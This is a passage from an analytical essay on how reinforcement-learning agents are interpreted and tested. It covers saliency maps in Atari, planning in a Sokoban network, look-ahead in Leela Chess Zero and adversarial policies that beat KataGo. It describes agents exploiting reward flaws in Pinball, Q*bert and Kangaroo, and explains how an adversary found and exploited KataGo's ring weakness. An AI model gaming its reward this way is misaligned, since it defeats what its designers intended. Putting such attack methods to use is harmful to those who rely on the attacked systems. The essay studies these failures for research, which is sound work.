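Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent, trained with A3C, beat the computer opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. While the agent was preparing this shot, the saliency map highlighted its paddle but not the ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the predictable movements of the ball and the opponent. That may be right, but the agent has a memory, and the blur used to make the map affects only the current image, so the agent could have known where the ball was from earlier images.

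They also tested whether the maps could reveal which networks relied on hints. They trained networks to predict an expert agent's moves and added pixels at the top of the screen that showed the expert's most likely move. Control networks received random pixels instead. Both kinds of network played well and looked alike in play, but the maps clearly showed which ones relied on the hints. When 31 students watched a network of each kind play Breakout, 35.5 per cent judged the control network more robust, and 58.1 per cent did after seeing the maps.

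Saliency maps can reveal a crude shortcut in a fixed place on the screen, but they did not reveal that the Pong agents relied on the opponent's paddle. They can also help find faults. Some partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents seemed to ignore the ghosts, which led Greydanus and colleagues to notice that the reward did not penalize being caught.

Problems arise when researchers use saliency maps to explain an agent's behaviour. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims that 11 papers had based on these maps. Forty of these tried to explain what the agent had learned, but only three came with any further experiment. Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own by changing the game itself with Tosch and colleagues' Toybox.

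In Breakout, saliency maps often highlight the area around a tunnel through the bricks, which suggests that the agent aims for tunnels. If it does, a tunnel elsewhere in the wall should be highlighted too. But when Atrey and colleagues shifted or mirrored the wall, the brightness around the tunnel varied depending on where the tunnel was, even when they moved the ball and paddle as well. The map may have been accurate, and the mistake was to infer from it that the agent had a general idea of tunnels. An agent could respond to a gap in one part of the wall and not in another, which would fit Tosch and colleagues' finding that their agent did not aim for a brick whose removal would complete a tunnel.

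In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, the score displayed on the screen was often as bright as the player's character. Changing the displayed score at random made the agent earn fewer points, typically because it died early. The agent may have used the displayed score to keep its place in a memorised route, which would make it brittle in a way that human players are not. But the displayed score was about as bright when the agent played badly as when it played well, so the maps didn't show which changes would hurt its play.

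The third explanation was that the agent watches enemies more closely as they approach. Nearby enemies looked brighter to the researchers on the saliency maps, but measurements over 1,000 frames showed at most a weak relationship between brightness and distance, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses separately. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) found no earlier computational comparison of how faithfully different maps reflect the decisions of such agents.

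### A network that plays Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so a single bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a model-free agent on this game. Its network, called DRC, keeps a separate memory for every square of the grid and has no built-in procedure for looking ahead. The version that later studies examined has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

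After a billion steps of training, DRC solved 99 per cent of new levels. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5 per cent on levels with seven. It solved about 5 per cent more of the harder levels when Guez and colleagues made it wait a few steps before its first move. A similar network without the grid-shaped memory gained nothing from waiting.

Guez and colleagues define planning by an agent's behaviour, namely whether it copes with new situations, learns from little data and makes good use of extra time. DRC plans by that definition, but a large collection of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. Other researchers therefore looked inside the network for the plans themselves.

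### Reading and changing the plan

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition of planning, under which an agent must form plans, evaluate them by their predicted consequences, and let them influence its actions. For every square of the grid, the researchers tried to read from DRC's memory the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to each.

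The probe multiplies the 32 numbers g that a layer stores for a square by a list of learned weights w for each possible answer k:

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

For each square, the probe chose the answer with the highest score. It had only 160 weights and could not see neighbouring squares, so it could hardly have worked out a route by itself. It did far better than a probe given the raw observation. Drawn on the board, its answers formed mostly connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the agent had extra time. In some levels, the network first marked an obvious route that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one.

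Bush and colleagues then tried to change the plan by adding a probe's weights to the memory:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

They built levels with a short and a long route, which the agent could either walk or push a box along. They marked squares on the short route as "never" and added a single arrow at the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made the same changes with random weights of a similar size.

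| Layer changed | Agent takes the long route | Random control | Box takes the long route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers set only the start of the long route, so the agent had to fill in the rest. This is good evidence that it acts on the plan. The result for boxes in layer 1 is weaker, because the control succeeded fairly often and its results varied a lot. The 200 levels of each type came from only 25 handmade designs, which the researchers rotated and mirrored.

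In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a tougher test on standard levels that an agent cannot solve greedily. Their probe for box movements predicted more than 90 per cent of moves 50 steps in advance. Changing the network's activity to send a box in another direction worked in 49.3 per cent of cases, and in 82.5 per cent it worked for at least one of the three other directions. Changes that would have trapped a box against a wall often failed.

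The probe for the agent's own movements shows why finding information in a network and showing that the agent uses it require separate tests. The probe was fairly accurate, with an F1 score (which penalises both missed moves and false alarms) of 72.3, compared with 86.4 for boxes. But changing the activity it read altered the agent's behaviour in only 7.1 per cent of cases, or 20.7 per cent when any of the other directions counted. The part of the plan that affects behaviour seems to be mostly about the boxes, with the agent's route largely following from it.

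Taufeeque and colleagues also explained why the agent sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although every step carries a small penalty. The plans the probe read were worse than usual at the start of these circles and improved faster during them. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start of the level removed about 75 per cent of the early circles. Agents trained with a smaller penalty for standing still often did that instead of walking. The circles therefore mostly give the agent time to compute.

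Extra time does not always help. With six steps of waiting, the agent solved 6.9 per cent of levels it had previously failed, but it failed 2.2 per cent of levels it had previously solved.

### How the network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later traced much of the process through the network's weights, no longer needing a probe. Each of the three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. In many channels, a high number means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a certain direction.

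The network starts short pieces of path at the boxes and the targets. Its filters then extend each piece one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target, until the pieces meet. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it. Where two directions compete for the same square, the stronger suppresses the other.

To test whether these channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps but let them respond to the current image. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut the rate by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of path channels does not explain the difference. Four other networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar channels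 and filters.

It is less clear whether this counts as search. Bush and colleagues think it strongly resembles a search that works from both ends at once. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value, because they could find no such values. Their 2025 study did find competition between paths, but this competition does not directly measure which path is better. The network normally selects a short path because it connects first. When the researchers planted a path of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares from completion, the network selected the longer one.

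The evidence for planning also comes mainly from one unusual type of network, DRC, in one game, Sokoban. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a more ordinary network and in Minipacman, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic game. Sokoban, with its grid and irreversible pushes, strongly rewards planning, and DRC's grid-shaped memory makes it easy to store a route. Most Atari agents have neither a game that rewards planning so strongly nor a memory so well suited to it.

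### Look-ahead in Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether Leela Chess Zero's policy network looks ahead to later moves or only recognises patterns in the current position. Leela normally uses search, but they studied the policy network alone, which chooses a move from a single evaluation of the board. The network is a transformer that stores a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares.

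They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activity for h4 should already affect its choice of the first move.

For each puzzle, the researchers altered the position slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, in a way that greatly changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They ran Leela on both positions and copied the activity for one square, at one layer, from the altered position's run into the original's. If Leela then gave the right move a lower probability, that square had held information Leela needed.

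Copying the activity for the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the right first move, log(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Copying lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average for the most influential square in each puzzle that was not directly involved in the first move, the third move or the alteration.

Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. This connection is one number among about 1.5 million of its kind, yet setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained network.

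These tests show that Leela uses information about the move it will make after its next one, at least in these puzzles, which the researchers chose because they seem to require look-ahead and Leela gets them right. The researchers do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they did not test whether it compares several lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) continued the work on the same network and identified more connections involved in look-ahead.

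### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes on AlphaZero's internal activity and found many concepts that human chess players use to judge a position. They drew on Stockfish for definitions, since its older versions contain handwritten formulas for things like king safety and threats. AlphaZero learned through self-play, so it had not copied these concepts from people. But a successful probe does not show that AlphaZero uses the concept to choose its moves.

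In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero that people might not know, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. The grandmasters first solved puzzles that illustrated a concept, then studied AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first ones.

One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle illustrating it, a grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square, e3. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn and creating a lasting weakness, and then retreated it to e3. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster agreed that the idea was clever. The grandmaster who trained on this concept found AlphaZero's plan in none of the four puzzles before training and in two of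 four afterwards.

That gain is very small. Someone with a constant 25 per cent chance of solving each puzzle would go from none to at least two about 8 per cent of the time by luck alone, and Schut and colleagues chose this case as an example of success. The puzzles also reward agreement with AlphaZero, so a player could score better by learning what kind of moves it picks, without playing better chess. Still, a grandmaster could follow the reasons for AlphaZero's unfamiliar moves once they were laid out, which would be unlikely if the moves were only quirks of the network.

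### Planning and failing

An agent can plan and still fail in positions that its plan covers. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek found this failure in the same Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied (*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025, since revised). They worked out which move the network would output if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer ranked the right move first, but the final output was a different move. Of the 8,648 such puzzles they examined, 45.6 per cent ended in checkmate.

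Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles and found that the look-ahead worked much as before, though the effects were somewhat smaller. The right move was usually a check or a capture, and 87.3 per cent of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, but the network mostly chose a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that the last layers had learned to prefer safe play, which is sensible in most games. To test this, they shifted the activity in a late layer so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. Random shifts helped much less.

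The same shift raised the solve rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, but the network failed 129 puzzles it had solved before. The last layers also greatly improve the network's play in whole games. Their bias toward safe moves causes errors mainly in unusual positions, and the full program can recover the lost solutions if it searches enough.

The Sokoban network, DRC, fails for a different reason, which is that its plans fade. DRC had trained only on 10 by 10 grids, and its output layer cannot accept larger ones. In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that layer with probes so that the rest of the network could play on larger grids. It solved some levels with three to four times the area of its training levels. But it failed on a simple zig-zag corridor once the grid reached 16 by 16, however much computing time it had. A person would need more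 moves in a longer corridor but no new idea, although nobody tested people on these levels.

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues found the cause in the path channels. The numbers that mark a path shrink as the network extends it, and beyond a certain length they are too small for the network to continue the path. Training had made the filters just strong enough for short distances. When the researchers multiplied the relevant weights by 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25, but the paths faded again on larger levels. Multiplying by a larger factor could leave the network unable to backtrack from a wrong path.

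The planning itself is brittle. The network's method would work for a corridor of any length, but the weights that implement it suit only the lengths that appeared in training. The network also fails on rare occasions at normal-sized levels. In one training level, it pushes a box onto a target, removes it to make room for a second box, and then swaps them again, without ever using the other free target.

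## What the failures do and do not imply

The Sokoban network plans well in ordinary levels but fails in a long corridor, so neither "it can plan" nor "it can't plan" describes it well. The same problem arises whenever someone infers from a failed test what an agent lacks. Critics of deep learning have made such inferences since the first experiments on altered games, and some of their conclusions go far beyond the evidence.

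### The concept of a paddle

In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) objected to the caption on a widely shared video of DeepMind's Breakout agent, according to which the system realises after 240 minutes of training that tunnelling through the wall works best. In his view, the agent has no idea what a wall or a tunnel is and has only learned what to do in a narrow set of situations. He calls the mistake overattribution, a term from animal psychology for crediting a creature with more understanding than its behaviour shows.

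His main evidence is Kansky and colleagues' test with the moved paddle. Written out, the argument runs:

1. An agent with the concept of a paddle would cope when the paddle sits a few pixels higher.
2. The A3C agent did not cope.
3. So the A3C agent does not have the concept of a paddle.

The reasoning is valid, so any fault must lie in the premises. A3C certainly did badly, though Kansky and colleagues never reported its score on the normal layout. Later experiments largely make up for this omission, because they showed similar collapses in agents with high scores on the unchanged game. The premise about concepts is more doubtful.

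People usually have concepts to some degree. A toddler who calls every four-legged animal a dog has part of the concept. Tosch and colleagues' Breakout agent usually scored well when the ball started at angles it had probably never encountered, so it had learned something about balls and paddles that applied beyond its past games. Marcus leaves room for this, since he denies only that the agent learned a "robust" concept of a wall. If concepts come in degrees, the moved paddle shows only that A3C lacked a general concept of a paddle, but that is still enough to make "realises" a poor word for what the agent did.

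An agent may also play well enough and misread the picture, as Gamrian and Goldberg's agent did when lines appeared in the background. But misreading can't explain every failure. The agents that Blüml and colleagues gave ready-made objects were insensitive to new colours, yet did much worse after most changes to how a game works. Nor can misreading explain failures against the frozen opponent in Pong, which looks exactly like the ordinary one.

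In normal Breakout the paddle never changes height, so during training a policy that works only at that height scores as well as a general one. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes a parallel case from image recognition. Given a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, most image networks answered "elephant", and researchers took this for a deep difference from human vision. Another team then trained the same kind of network on pictures in which texture no longer revealed the answer, and it learned to use shape. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* similarly argues that nobody should expect a program that recognises pedestrians to know what the street signs say.

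A3C still lacks the missing concept, even if its training never required it. But the training objection means that one agent's failure doesn't show that the whole method has the same limit. Marcus partly draws that broader conclusion, arguing that networks generalise well only when the test resembles their training data, and that the solutions deep reinforcement learning finds are often extremely superficial. The second claim is defensible because of the word "often". Tsimenidis (2020), in *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, drops that qualifier and calls the failure of neural networks to extrapolate "absolute". This is false, since the Sokoban network coped with extra boxes, and Mészáros and colleagues' chess network solved most puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces.

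### What machines would need to play like people

Lake and colleagues start from the same kind of evidence and ask what an agent would need in order to learn Frostbite as people do. They contrast learning as pattern recognition, which finds features that predict a label or a reward, with learning as model building, which works out what causes what and uses this to explain events, imagine alternatives and plan. They think human thought is fundamentally model building, so they recommend that machines build causal models, ground their learning in an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds, and combine familiar parts into new ideas. Machines should also learn to learn, so that experience with one task speeds up the next.

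Several of these abilities appear very early in people. At two months, infants expect objects to persist, hold together and move along continuous paths, and by their first birthday they have some grasp of inertia, support and containment. A child who watches an expert play a new video game can assume that the figure on the screen is trying to get some things and avoid others, and can tell from this which objects are good. DQN had no such help and depended on the points Frostbite gives for each ice floe. Without those points, it would have had to finish an igloo by accident before it could learn that igloos matter.

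Even if people learn Frostbite by building causal models, a machine might learn it equally fast in another way. Lake and colleagues partly avoid this objection by limiting their claims to machines meant to learn and think like people, so a high score that a machine achieves by other means doesn't refute them. It is also hard to prove that an ingredient is necessary by building a system that has it. Kansky and colleagues' Schema Network, which had objects and causal rules, coped with the moved paddle in Breakout. This shows that such ingredients can be enough for that game, though Marcus notes that the program apparently lacked DQN's ability to learn many games. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) warn against confusing sufficient mechanisms with necessary ones. They found that feedback connections might not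 be necessary for certain visual reasoning tasks that earlier work had suggested require them.

Nineteen DeepMind researchers replied to Lake and colleagues in *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). They accept the list of ingredients, including the need for internal models and prior knowledge, but disagree about who should supply them. Lake and colleagues take no position on whether the ingredients are innate, learned or built in, which the DeepMind group think gives programmers licence to hand-code detailed knowledge. Programmers can draw on mature sciences for physics and psychology, but it is much less clear how anyone would write down a model of Japanese cuisine or ice skating. Even Frostbite draws on what people know about igloos, polar bears, cold water and extra lives.

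Botvinick and colleagues also question how the two sides count experience. Lake and colleagues built a program that learns a new handwritten character from one example, and they pointed out that a rival neural network could do something similar only after extensive pretraining. But the program's designers built in pen strokes as its basic parts, which they knew about from their own long experience of writing. Botvinick and colleagues regard that experience as pretraining too.

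They approve of building very general assumptions into agents, such as filters that treat a pattern alike wherever it appears in an image, as long as learning fills in the details. They also think a model is valuable because it supports good decisions, whether or not it is exactly true. Newton's mechanics, for example, is too crude for particle physics but adequate for everyday purposes. Similarly, an agent's model should suit the range of tasks the agent is likely to meet.

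Since 2017, built-in knowledge has helped where researchers could supply it. For example, Derstroff and colleagues' Atari agent, which was given relative positions, was much less brittle, which supports Lake and colleagues. But agents have also learned a good deal without such help. MuZero and Dreamer learn models of their games, and BBF, a model-free agent, learned Frostbite far faster than DQN. After training on billions of tasks, DeepMind's AdA can often work out the hidden rules of a new one within a few attempts. This is an example of learning to learn, which was on Lake and colleagues' list and which the DeepMind group expected agents to acquire through training.

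The learned models have mostly been narrow, like MuZero's, which predicts poorly for actions the agent seldom chooses. DeepMind's position can explain this, because an agent with only one task needs only a narrow model. More varied training would then be a better remedy than hand-written physics, although AdA, despite its varied training, still failed when it had to use one object as a tool to move another. On this evidence, DQN lacked much of what Lake and colleagues said it lacked, but agents could learn a large part of it, as DeepMind argued.

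### Whether reward is enough

*Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver and colleagues, hypothesised that maximising reward in a rich enough environment could by itself produce the abilities that make up intelligence. Blüml and colleagues present agents' failures on simplified Atari games as evidence against this. They conclude that without the right biases and evaluations, reward is not enough to build agents that truly understand.

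Their experiments don't support such a general conclusion. Each agent trained on a single unchanging game, which isn't a rich environment. Cars never stop in normal Freeway, so reward never depends on how the agent handles a stopped car. When training did include a change, reward was sometimes enough, as with the PPO agent trained against the freezing Pong opponent. The object-based agents, which Blüml and colleagues see as a more promising direction, also failed on many of the changes, so the study doesn't show that human-like biases would succeed where reward fails.

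The study's title says that such agents are "not even close to Human Intelligence". The paper defines intelligence in a footnote as the ability to adapt to structural simplifications that people handle with ease. The title fits most of the results under that definition, but readers who see only the title will probably take it as a broader claim.

No experiment can count against Silver and colleagues' hypothesis if its defenders can blame every failure on an environment that wasn't rich enough. The CoinRun agents trained on 100,000 different levels, which sounds rich, but they still ran past the coin because its position had never varied in training. A fair test would define a rich environment in advance, train an agent there, and then change the tasks in ways that people handle easily.

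### Excuses for people and for machines

Someone who stumbles over a long sentence usually still knows the grammar. Linguists call this knowledge competence and the speaker's use of it performance. Firestone wants researchers to apply this distinction to machines before concluding from a failure that a machine lacks an ability. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so poor motor control may hide what they know.

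The distinction can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees that grow up near people don't learn to speak, but this might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. To test this, researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never learned its grammar.

Firestone recommends putting human limits on machines, putting machine limits on people, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. People can't see many of the tiny image changes that fool a network, for example. But when one team designed changes to fool networks that received images through a simulated retina, the altered cats looked like dogs to people too, at least at a brief glance. Another experiment limited people to labels available to the network. They saw meaningless patterns that networks had confidently labelled as familiar objects,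 and they chose the network's label more often than chance would predict.

Buckner (2021) argues in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* that critics often compare machines with an idealised picture of people, a bias he calls anthropofabulation. He sees it in the complaint that deep learning needs too much data. AlphaGo played more than 100 million games against itself, while Lee Sedol can't have played more than about 50,000 in his life. Buckner replies that critics undercount human experience. Ten minutes with a new toy may give an infant tens of thousands of useful views of it, and the brain replays them during sleep.

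Buckner's way of counting human experience changes little for play within Frostbite itself. He puts human vision at roughly 10 to 12 images a second, so a person sees at most about 14,400 images in 20 minutes of play, compared with DQN's 200 million frames. Those 20 minutes also leave no time for sleep. His argument is stronger for the years before play, when people learn most of what they use in the game.

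He has a stronger case on exploits. Players of Fallout 4 found they could earn experience points by building and dismantling copper statues, and some did this for twelve hours straight. People expect the developers to fix the exploit and don't conclude that the players misunderstood the game. The same excuse applies to the Pinball agent that nudges the table and the Q\*bert agent that lures its enemy off the pyramid. But the Fallout players could presumably also play the game normally, whereas the Kangaroo agent that punches monkeys never learned to climb to the joey.

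Buckner deliberately leaves aside the criticisms that networks transfer poorly to very different tasks or images and that they can't tell causes from correlations. His replies therefore don't rebut most of the evidence from altered games.

Still, researchers sometimes excuse in people what they hold against machines. Blüml and colleagues attribute people's lower scores in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze to tiredness or memorised safe routes. They treat the agents' larger drops as evidence of misaligned policies, although memorised routes would explain those too. *Anthropocentric bias* (2024) criticises a similar asymmetry in research on language models, where researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence in only one direction.

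Firestone's recommendations can help interpret PPO's losses to the frozen opponent in Pong. Giving the agent human limits, such as slower reactions, would only have made it worse. The PPO agent trained on the changed version played it very well, so the game's images and controls were not the obstacle either. The original agent therefore seems to have lacked the competence to play without cues from a moving opponent.

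The human results in the Pong comparison are weaker evidence, because the testers could keep learning and lost heavily in both versions. A fairer test would use better players and count only their first few points after the change.

With a little search, KataGo almost stops passing too early, so that failure is largely one of performance, like a mistake someone makes when they have no time to think. The ring attack, by contrast, usually works even when KataGo searches ten million visits per move. KataGo knew the rules and could have played the saving moves, so it is hard to name an outside limit that held it back. It appears to lack knowledge about rings that beginners have.

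People don't seem to have this particular blind spot of KataGo's, but they may have others like it. No one has trained an adversary against a person the way one was trained against KataGo, and the experiment with the simulated retina suggests that people have exploitable weaknesses too.

A deeper difference may be how quickly people and networks learn from their mistakes. Firestone accepts one such gap in vision, where networks of a common type had great trouble judging whether two shapes were the same. On one problem that people solve after about six examples, the best network did no better than chance after a million. KataGo's case is less extreme, since it has improved with training on rings, but David Wu says it too needs far more examples than people do.

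### From average skill to reliability

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* concludes from KataGo's losses that high average skill does not guarantee reliability in the worst case. KataGo plays far better on average than any person, but an opponent that plays badly by normal standards beats it almost every time. This conclusion doesn't depend on what KataGo understands.

Some made-up numbers show how the two can come apart. Suppose that a program wins 99 per cent of ordinary games but loses every game in which a certain kind of position arises. If p is the share of games with such a position, the program's win rate is

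$$w = 0.99\,(1-p)$$

Suppose an agent always loses when a certain position arises and wins 99 per cent of its other games. When nobody aims for the position, it might arise in one game in 100,000. The win rate is then 98.999 per cent, and normal results would never reveal the weakness. An opponent who can bring the position about in 97 per cent of games reduces the win rate to about 3 per cent.

Perfect play in Go is out of reach, and every imperfect player has some opponent that beats it, so KataGo was bound to have weaknesses. One could object that finding one therefore proves nothing. Wang and colleagues agree that the weaknesses must exist, but they wanted to know how hard it would be to find and exploit them.

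KataGo's weakness is much worse than imperfection alone implies, since an imperfect player might make only mistakes that a nearly perfect opponent could punish. The adversary took far less computing to train than KataGo and loses to beginners, so it didn't win by being the better player. Giving the adversary more than 600 search visits per move didn't help and may have hurt. People can also learn the attack and carry it out without a computer.

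KataGo's weaknesses were also surprising given earlier theoretical work, which had argued that in real games such as Go, cycles like rock, paper, scissors become rarer as players get stronger. Go players had practised and analysed games with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before.

One clear counterexample refutes the idea that high average skill always brings reliability, but it doesn't show that the two are unrelated. More search made KataGo both stronger and harder to exploit. The counterexample also doesn't show how common such weaknesses are in other fields, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

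### Today's general-purpose systems

Wang and colleagues meant their work to apply to other AI systems from the start. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, since it was far stronger than human players and Go is a contest between opponents. They argued in 2023 that if even KataGo had such weaknesses, many other systems probably did too, and that similar failures in automated trading or self-driving cars could be disastrous. They also noted that language models were still below human level at many tasks. General-purpose models have since overtaken people at many of those tasks, but that is little reassurance because KataGo was superhuman too.

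In 2025, Blüml and colleagues recommended testing agents on variations withheld from training, including in settings more complex than Atari. They hope this will expose systems that pursue the wrong goal before deployment. They caution that Atari's simple graphics may not represent realistic settings and that agents could overfit to the published variations. Without a common scale of difficulty, it is also hard to know what a given drop in score means.

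Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogy and abstraction in people and machines, argued for the same kind of testing in a keynote at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. In the written version, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, she says a language model's benchmark scores rarely predict what it can do in the real world. Models may have seen the questions before or found shortcuts, and evaluators seldom check whether small changes to the questions affect the scores. She wants AI researchers to adopt the habits of people who study babies and animals, above all designing control experiments that could disprove their own explanations.

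One of her examples closely resembles the experiments on altered games. GPT-3 had done about as well as people or better on several tests of analogy, including letter puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Mitchell and Martha Lewis then specified a different alphabet, with some letters reordered or symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did substantially worse.

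Mitchell's group also gave people and several models, including OpenAI's o3, a set of simple visual puzzles and asked them to state the rule behind each answer. When the models' answers were right, their rules matched the intended one about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for people. This suggests that models reach the right answer for an unintended reason more often than people do. But the rule that a person or model states may not be the one they used. Buckner describes experiments in which the experimenter secretly swaps people's choices for others, and people then confidently explain choices they never made. Newer models have also replaced the ones in both of Mitchell's examples.

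The results from 2026 are mixed. Pleiss and colleagues found that language models made many more illegal chess moves on unfamiliar boards, much as Atari agents fail in unfamiliar versions of a game. OpenAI's work on GPT-Red was more encouraging, because training on varied attacks helped GPT-5.6 resist many attacks that the researchers had held out of training.

The Atari results are a poor guide to general-purpose models in at least one respect. DQN learned a single game and had no input for a goal, so nobody could tell it that the cars in Freeway had stopped. A language model is trained on a wide range of material and can be given a new goal in a sentence, which partly answers Lake and colleagues' criticism of DQN in Frostbite. The Go results are harder to dismiss on these grounds. KataGo had trained on tens of millions of games, looked ahead before every move, and had a clear reward for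 the skill it lacked. Its trouble with rings of stones became widely known only after researchers trained an opponent to look for weaknesses.
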